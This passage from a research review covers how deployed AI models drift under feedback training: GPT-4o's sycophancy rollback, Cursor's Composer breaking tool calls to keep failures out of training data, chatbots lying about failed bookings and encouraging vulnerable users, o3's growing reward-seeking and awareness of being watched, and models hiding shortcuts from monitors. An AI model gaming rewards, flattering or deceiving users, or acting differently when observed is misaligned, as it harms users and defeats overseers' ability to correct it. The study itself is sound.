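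| Fitness-seekers that become ambitious | Not at first; yes if they are capable enough at release | Yes | Possibly, but the usual starting point is gone |

In the first two rows, the systems start out aligned, and people lose control because the systems' goals drift. Critch's 2024 scenario also has an aligned start, but people lose control even though the systems go on obeying their users.

Mallen's accounts are harder to classify because they usually begin with a milder misalignment, such as an AI that schemes only in rare situations or one that cares too much about its scores. Drift then makes this limited fault dangerous. An ambitious task or long reflection might still change the goals of an AI that began with the intended ones in every situation, and Mallen says that this instability isn't unique to fitness-seekers. But much of his argument for expecting trouble would not apply to such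 an AI, so fixing the milder fault would help a great deal. Mallen expects developers to notice the fault, since fitness-seekers tend to cheat in visible ways, but he doubts that anything they see will be alarming enough to make them stop.

### What a test before release can show

Developers and government institutes test a model before release, assuming that users will get the same model. Oxford AIGI compares this to giving a driving test to a car that will later rebuild its own engine. CodeBot, its imaginary coding assistant, might know little about breaking into computers when evaluators test it, then learn a good deal from security researchers who use it for legitimate work. It might also learn to recognize evaluators' formal, systematic questions and become more careful only when it sees them.

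Continuous testing would not entirely solve this, because CodeBot also learns from the tests and might learn to pass them without becoming safe. Oxford AIGI suggests other remedies, none of them fully developed. Regulators could require a new evaluation whenever a system moves too far from the tested version, or require logs of what it has learned. Developers could try to keep safety behavior in a part of the network that doesn't change. Researchers might also find the internal features, perhaps 50 of them, that make a model refuse dangerous requests, then check after every update that those features still work.

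Oxford AIGI leaves memory out of its definition of continual learning, but memory causes similar problems for testers. If there were one bad note in every 10,000 sessions (an invented figure), a test of 1,000 sessions would have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one. Mallen points out that developers could fill a test memory with as many notes as a real one contains, but they could hardly reproduce months in which each note influenced the next. They could instead repeat the tests during deployment, but by then the testers may be busy with the next model.

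Safety training currently comes near the end of a model's development, so it can correct what came before. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage, and safety training loses it if the agent keeps learning after deployment. Removing dangerous information from the original training data would have a similar problem, because the agent could learn it later.

Tests can miss important failures even if no goals change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. This worked because people noticed the failures while the model had few users.

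Mallen found that, of recent reports from five AI companies, only Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model discussed misalignment spreading during deployment. Anthropic's main reassurance was that Mythos was not good enough at planning and stealth to do this unnoticed. Mallen largely agreed, but expected this to change soon. He also noticed that the report's overall risk assessment did not cover the subject.

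*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (Pacchiardi et al., 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, to test how a system develops and not just how it behaves on one day. Evaluators would put an agent through many sessions with simulated users and train a second model to predict the agent's later behavior from its current state. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that learning systems may be chaotic, which would make this difficult. If small differences in early experience lead to very different agents, an agent that stays honest through a hundred simulated sessions may still change when it is first deployed at a law firm.

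## Two products retrained on their users' reactions

OpenAI and Cursor have each published a fairly detailed account of what went wrong when they trained a product on its users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people so much. Cursor, which makes a code editor, began retraining its coding agent several times a day on live use, and the agent learned two tricks for avoiding bad scores. In both cases, deployment feedback made an acceptable product worse, but people could see the problem and reverse it.

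### How OpenAI updates a model

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI often tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them.

OpenAI starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each signal gets.

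Before releasing a new version, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that mostly concern malicious users. Experienced staff also talk to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks." Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people using the old one.

The April update included changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is often informative because it usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

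Changes that look fine separately can do this together. Suppose, in an invented example, that the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users rate the frank one 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 percent | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40 percent | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If one change shifts 20 percent of the weight to users' ratings, the frank answer still scores higher than the flattering one, but two such changes in the same update make training favor flattery.

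It isn't clear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, and attributes the update to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for years.

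### Good results and a bad feeling

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

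The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* describes a clearer warning. A version called "HH" internally did best in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritize engagement. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

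On either account, users' approval helped train the model and then helped decide whether it was good enough to release. The A/B test could show that the new version pleased users more, but not whether pleasing them was a good measure of its quality.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. The model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one case described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

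By Sunday, the problem was clear to OpenAI, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that an OpenAI model designer had also blamed the update's original system prompt for some unintended behavior, so the new reward signal may not have been the only cause.

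The Decoder reports that the restored version had sycophancy issues of its own. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes puzzling emails that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received in March, before the update, from people who reported incredible conversations with a chatbot that they felt understood them. OpenAI reversed the sudden increase in flattery in less than a week, but a milder form had apparently been in use for some time.

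### A new version every five hours

Cursor's agent, Composer, writes and edits code at a programmer's request. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor had added training on real sessions because a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving Composer instructions is not.

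Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a function. Composer edits the code, and the programmer keeps the edit, undoes it or writes back to complain. The editor records these reactions, and Cursor turns them into rewards. After collecting billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, Cursor uses the rewards to adjust all the weights. It then runs automated tests on the new version and, if they show no significant decline, releases it to users and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

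The short cycle also helps training, because each version learns almost entirely from its own interactions rather than those of an older version that behaved differently. Jackson and colleagues write that training on older data would be harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3 percent. These improvements are modest, and the first two figures measure the kind of user reaction that Cursor trains on, so they are stronger evidence of happier users than of better code.

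Cursor had first used this method on Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the cycle was even shorter for Tab, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

They explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. Tab therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25 percent. After this training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the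 same number of requests, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

### Two tricks for avoiding a bad score

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Discarding an example doesn't reward the invalid call, but training presumably kept discouraging the other things Composer did on hard tasks, so invalid calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem.

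The second trick was harder to distinguish from good behavior. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Under Tab's simplified reward, for example, an edit with a 15 percent chance of acceptance would have an expected reward of −0.10, while a question would score 0.

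Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent when it was unsure and Composer to ask about ambiguous requests. But because of a quirk in Composer's reward, asking more questions never became a disadvantage. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline in edits through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the editing rate.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, since it can use faults anywhere between data collection and scoring. But they argue that such exploits are harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

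This argument is persuasive for needless questions, because a programmer who wanted an edit will notice if there isn't one. It is less persuasive for flattery, since some of GPT-4o's users rewarded the behavior that others complained about. Code can also have faults that nobody notices for months, and Cursor's measure counts an edit that stays in the code as a success even if it contains a security flaw. As the post says, the argument holds if the reward "truly captures what users want," but that is the hardest condition to meet.

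Cursor expects agents to work for hours before reporting back, so users would judge whole results rather than single edits. This feedback should be less frequent but clearer, though it will still depend on how carefully users check the results.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Meta with its chatbot. It used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users attach to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a second model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

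They then compared three versions with real users. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent, from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent with the small weight and by 16 percent with the larger one.

The version with the larger weight also began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. Their share of all messages rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues could limit the problem by giving hearts less weight, but considered a complete solution an open problem.

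Meta also retrained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. The goal was to increase user engagement, and seven of those eight versions did so in week-long A/B tests.

Version 12 was the exception. Meta's reward model, which estimates how engaging an answer is, rated this version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time on conversations from real users, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent. But one of Meta's two main measures of engagement fell by 2.9 percent, and the other barely changed. Training had made the model produce more answers that the reward model overrated. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning, which is a sensible response to Goodhart's law.

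Nie and colleagues also chose not to use users' reactions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Like Han and colleagues, they found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments are common. They compared this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Meta relied mostly on trained annotators and used predicted reactions only to help select training examples.

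This caution protected Meta from one bad proxy, the reward model, but engagement is a proxy too. The A/B tests could show that the reward model had misjudged how engaging version 12 was, but not whether spending more time talking to the characters was good for people. Meta tracked safety and other qualities separately, but a character that made users lonelier and more talkative would have done well in these tests.

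### How common is live training?

Large companies use deployment feedback, but Cursor's rapid cycle seems unusual. In their post about Tab, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other language model providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labelers, and released a new model every few months. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, published in March 2026, likewise described models as static once deployed. *Position*, a June 2026 paper, argued that deployed systems should keep learning because many already receive feedback. Recommendation systems, for example, record what users engage with, and coding assistants measure how often users accept their suggestions. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning currently stop learning once deployed.

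The technical obstacles are getting smaller. *CLaaS* (2026), also from June, presents a system that collects an agent's interactions, trains on them in the background and loads the new weights while the agent stays in service. It works through an ordinary chat interface, so a company wouldn't have to build everything Cursor built.

Even at Cursor, live feedback is only part of the training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, with extra rewards for good style and communication. When the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, the developers could add a reward to discourage this. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* emphasizes artificial tasks. Training for this next version used 25 times as many of them as before. These tasks had loopholes too. In one, the model was supposed to rebuild a deleted feature,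 but it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file.

Data from real use can also enter a model's training without becoming a reward. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* announced a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI using trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between programmers and agents. SpaceX later bought Cursor and renamed the product, as Smith (2026) reported in December in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. Smith sees verification as the growing bottleneck in software development. If programmers have less time to check each agent's work, their reactions will become a less reliable training signal.

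### Drift or a faulty signal?

The feedback signal was at fault in both main cases. GPT-4o's ratings rewarded flattery, and Composer's scoring rules didn't account for broken calls and rewarded needless questions. But GPT-4o doesn't quite fit the definition of a faulty signal used here, because the signal must be wrong from the first training run onward. Its earlier signals were probably somewhat faulty, given the problems with the March version, but the April update made them worse.

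It is harder to say whether either system's goals drifted. A flattering model might be pursuing approval, have a mistaken idea of what helps people, or just have a habit of agreeing. Its behavior alone doesn't show which, and the same is true of CodeBot's refusals.

OpenAI's description suggests that each update starts again from a base model. If so, the April version may not have inherited its predecessor's goals. ChatGPT as a product would still have changed, but the new ratings would have had no inherited good goals to weaken. Companies that build updates this way can't count on a well-behaved earlier version to protect the next one.

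Composer is more like the grocery's pricing system, because each update adjusts the weights of the version already in use. Still, its tricks don't clearly show a new goal. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke its tool calls "deliberately," but reinforcement learning can produce this pattern without any plan. In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary the feedback and test more directly for new goals.

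Freezing either system at first deployment would have prevented these particular problems. Starting with an aligned system might not have, because the same scores would still have favored flattery and needless questions. But people never lost control of either product, so the two tests can only show what produced the bad behavior.

### When would the correction fail?

OpenAI's problem was easy to see partly because it appeared all at once. A new version every five hours adds up to about 1,750 updates a year. If each update made a model 0.1 percent more flattering, the model would be almost six times as flattering after a year, but comparing any two neighboring versions would show almost no difference. Companies can guard against this by also comparing new versions with much older ones, if they measure the right thing. Cursor could see its editing rate fall because it was already tracking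 that rate.

Correction also depends on someone being dissatisfied. Many users found GPT-4o's flattery ridiculous, but a subtler version might have pleased nearly everyone, including the people whose judgment it was making worse. Their ratings would then have supported the next update. This would resemble Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay, in which systems score well by changing what people believe.

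OpenAI also had an earlier version that it could restore in a day, and it was willing to give up whatever engagement the new one had gained. Restoring an old version and giving up engagement would both be harder for a company that had rebuilt its business around the new version, or whose rivals hadn't reversed similar changes. The commercial pressure continued after April. According to The Decoder, OpenAI added stricter safeguards to GPT-5 later in 2025 but also brought back a warmer tone.

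The harm was also limited, though the stakes were not low. Most flattering answers do little damage, but a single conversation with someone who is ill or considering something impulsive can do a great deal, and restoring an old version doesn't undo that damage.

At the end of Christiano's 2021 story, the machines try to stop people from correcting them. Neither system did this, but Composer's broken tool calls had a similar effect on a very small scale. They kept its failures out of the data that would have trained it to do better, so more rounds of the same training wouldn't have solved the problem. Someone at Cursor had to notice what was missing from the data and change the rule.

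## Experiments on whether further training changes what a model pursues

OpenAI and Cursor could see that their products had changed, but not whether either one had begun to pursue something new. Researchers have more control in an experiment because they can choose the starting model, write the scoring rule, and test the model again after more training. Even then, a change in behavior may reflect a new goal, more skill at pursuing an old one, or just a habit.

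### Chatbots that please simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, had the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. A company that retrained a chatbot on real users' ratings would repeat much the same cycle.

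In one of the four settings, a user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users tell a chatbot therapist that they are tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, and give better ratings if it encourages them. The starting model almost never encouraged them, but after a few rounds of training its successors did, and they became more extreme with further training.

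Most real users presumably would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The chatbot still learned the behavior when only 2 percent of them, the vulnerable users, rewarded it. It identified these users from the information it had about them and gave everyone else normal advice. A test with 20 random users would have about a two-in-three chance of including no vulnerable ones. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

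Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Mixing safety training into each round barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led the chatbot to subtler manipulation.

The main limitation is that the researchers invented the users. The descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real people rarely make this so obvious. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, so no user returned later to report a problem such as a missing ticket.

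Still, this is the closest experimental match for the grocery's pricing system. The starting model behaved well, the ratings were faulty, and repeated training on them made its behavior worse. A frozen copy would have kept giving decent advice. The training did more than add skill, because the original model could surely have encouraged someone tempted by drugs to take them, but didn't. It is less clear that the new behavior served a new goal. When the researchers gave the trained models a private scratchpad, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but mostly the models made up justifications for whatever training had rewarded. This behavior fits either a chatbot that pursues approval or one with several bad habits.

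### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages and the reasoning that led to them. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

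The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o, look for harmful content in messages about products, candidates and articles that had not come up in training. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found any.

| Harmful content | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
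| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Nearly all the rates went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful, but many of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 percent rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 of Qwen's 1,024 posts to about 49. Llama's posts became more accurate and still attracted slightly more readers.

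The link between success and dishonesty is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent. Under that same method, Qwen's false claims about products rose by more than half, while its sales hardly changed.

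El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent). The simulated customers had preferred it about 55.9 percent of the time, so at least in this case they were a good guide to persuasiveness.

The experiment can't show whether training changed the models' goals or their skills. A model that imitates winning messages will copy whatever they contain, including exaggerations, whether or not it has the goal of increasing sales. Each model also went through its training data only once. In a real market, the new pitches would compete against each other, and the winners would become data for the next round of training.

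### Whose side does the model take?

To find out whether a model is trying to please whoever scores it, researchers need a case where pleasing the scorer and doing the right thing require different behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues created such cases by changing what a model believes. Their study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. It used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's abilities. These versions had no safety training.

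The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on made-up documents. One copy learned that its grader (the automated process that scores its work) rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

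| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any of these documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. Højmark and colleagues see this as some evidence that the late version behaves well only when it expects a reward for doing so.

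A similar trend appeared in coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preference over that of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little during the run. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, training the model to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

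A later version of a model might normally please its grader more because it has a better idea of what the grader wants. This design rules out that explanation, because the documents gave every version this information. Another explanation based on skill is harder to rule out: later versions may be better at applying what they have read, which could magnify a small preference for the grader that was there from the start. The results for conflicts without the grader count against this, because other small preferences should then have grown too. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to showing that further training changed what a model pursues.

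The study doesn't show whether the model values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, since its definition of reward-seeking covers both. The change also happened before release, so in the terms used here it shows how initial misalignment could form rather than how a model drifts later. But the same pressure could presumably continue after release if developers kept training the model the same way.

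The finding may not hold for every model. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) described an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training may have been too light or too different from o3's to produce the effect.

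### Thinking about the watchers

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied what the model wrote in its reasoning during the same o3 run. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model when this isn't part of its task. An example is reasoning about whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

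During the run, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although none of its training tasks were about alignment. Metagaming more broadly also increased in tests of ordinary engineering ability. In some tests the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also began to use odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it.

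However, in a closer look at a few of the alignment tests, o3's rate of misaligned actions rose and fell but ended near where it started. The study therefore shows that o3 gained a skill, or at least a habit of thought, but not whether its goals changed. A model may think more about its grader because satisfying the grader has become one of its goals, or because such thinking has helped it solve problems.

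Later alignment training had mixed effects. In a test where a model could falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent and metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. In a test where a high score would lead to the model not being deployed, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misbehavior from 1.7 to 10.8 percent of samples. The improvement in the first test is ambiguous, since the model may have learned to be honest or just to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes another training process that penalized open discussion of shortcuts. Afterward, the share of shortcuts that a model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

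Metagaming is rare in actual use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. But they describe how deployment could encourage it. When developers catch a model misbehaving, they turn the incident into a new test and try to improve the model's results. If a model misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is watching, its remaining misbehavior won't end up in the tests, much as Cotra's patient model avoids penalties.

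### How a trait spreads

These studies measure what changed in particular models, but predicting the effects of deployment feedback requires a more general account. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026) uses one from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with success.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in a share *p* of its answers. Flattering answers earn an average reward of *a* and other answers earn *b*. If each round of training makes answers more or less common in proportion to their reward, the share of flattering answers changes by

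*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / (average reward).

The top of this fraction is the covariance between flattery and reward, a measure of how much the two go together. With *p* = 0.1, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, the average reward is 0.62, and the share of flattering answers rises in one round by 0.018/0.62, or about 3 percentage points. After eight rounds, more than half of the answers are flattering.

The equation tracked the trait's spread very well in the paper's artificial test case, though real training methods are more complicated. The trait in that test had no effect on the reward but tended to occur in actions that were good for other reasons. Meta's chatbot may have learned its goodbyes in a similar way.

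If *p* is exactly zero, the share never changes, however strongly training would reward flattery. But if even one answer in 10,000 is flattering at first, more than half are flattering after 33 rounds. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can greatly amplify deliberately planted behavior that was almost invisible beforehand. Another simple model, in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* from the research group Geodesic, illustrates how training can favor whatever is already common in the starting model.

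This blurs the line between goals that drift after release and goals that were bad from the start. A system that flatters once in 10,000 answers is well behaved for practical purposes, and nobody would say that it pursues approval. If retraining makes it pursue approval, its goals have drifted, but the drift began with a tendency it already had at release.

### Would varied work favor reward-seeking?

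In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

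Suppose a model does 1,000 training exercises, split evenly among several environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 100 chances to earn a reward if there are ten environments, but only ten chances if there are 100. A strategy that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader will check, has 1,000 chances in either case. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could similarly make reward-seeking dominant, even if it was very unlikely at first.

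Deployment can be about as varied as any training. A widely used assistant might draft a contract, fix a program and comfort a student within the same minute, with a different person judging each result. Under the framework, a model trained on all these reactions would seek reward more than one trained on a single job. A model that learned only from one law firm would be more likely to pick up local habits, such as rounding up time sheets.

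However, trying to help people is also a strategy that works almost everywhere. Varied feedback therefore favors reward-seeking over good intentions only if the scores contain errors, as they do for Cotra's Alex. If users nearly always rewarded what was good for them, varied feedback could strengthen helpfulness just as well. The prediction also depends on how much feedback there is. If users rate only one message in a thousand, even a strategy that earns high ratings may take a long time to spread. None of the experiments above tests the prediction on feedback from real use.

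### One model, frozen and retrained

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory runs. Both studies of o3 tracked a model during training before its release, and El and Zou trained their models once. Williams and colleagues came closer to deployment by collecting new conversations with each version, but their users never grew suspicious or came to depend on the chatbot. In the accounts of gradual loss of control, by contrast, people and systems respond to each other for years.

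Developers could directly separate drift from initial misalignment by copying one model several times on the day of its release. They would freeze some copies and retrain others on feedback from real customers. They would give a third group the same amount of retraining, but with scores that experts had carefully checked. This group is needed because further training of almost any kind might weaken a model's safety training. Every month, the developers would run the same tests on temporary duplicates of all the copies, so that nothing from the tests entered later training.

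The tests would have to detect goals as well as bad behavior. Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by teaching one copy of the model that customers give high ratings to advice that is bad for them, and teaching another copy the opposite. They would then check whether each copy's recommendations followed the ratings it had been taught to expect.

The researchers would also have to check whether a frozen copy already had the wrong goal but lacked the skill to act on it. They could tell it what the retrained copies had learned, such as which customers can't shop elsewhere. If it immediately began to exploit those customers, it already had the wrong goal.

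| Frozen copies | Copies retrained on customer feedback | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the ratings from the first month | Follow them about as often | Initial misalignment |
| Help customers until told about a new trick, then use it | Discover the trick and use it | Initial misalignment, with skill added later |
| Help customers even when told about the trick | Come to follow the ratings | Drift |
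| Help customers | Help customers, more skillfully | A change of skill only |

If the copies with carefully checked scores changed just as much, the cause would probably be retraining itself and not the customers' faulty feedback.

An experiment would need more than one retrained copy of a model. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own rewards. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, others produced word salad, and one style of answer resembled a party loyalist's. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and rewards from customers would probably lead to less variation. But if chance can change a model this much, a single retrained copy might change for reasons that have little to do with the feedback.

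Small changes would also take time to show up. With 300 test questions, a measured rate of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a shift of one point a month would be too small to detect from one test to the next but fairly clear after a year.

This comparison is hardest to interpret when the model recognizes the tests. If the model already had a bad goal at release but hid it, the frozen copy would look aligned. If a retrained copy later stopped hiding that goal, researchers could mistake the change for drift. They could look for the hidden goal by giving the frozen copy convincing opportunities to act on it, but the o3 studies suggest that models are getting better at suspecting that someone is watching.
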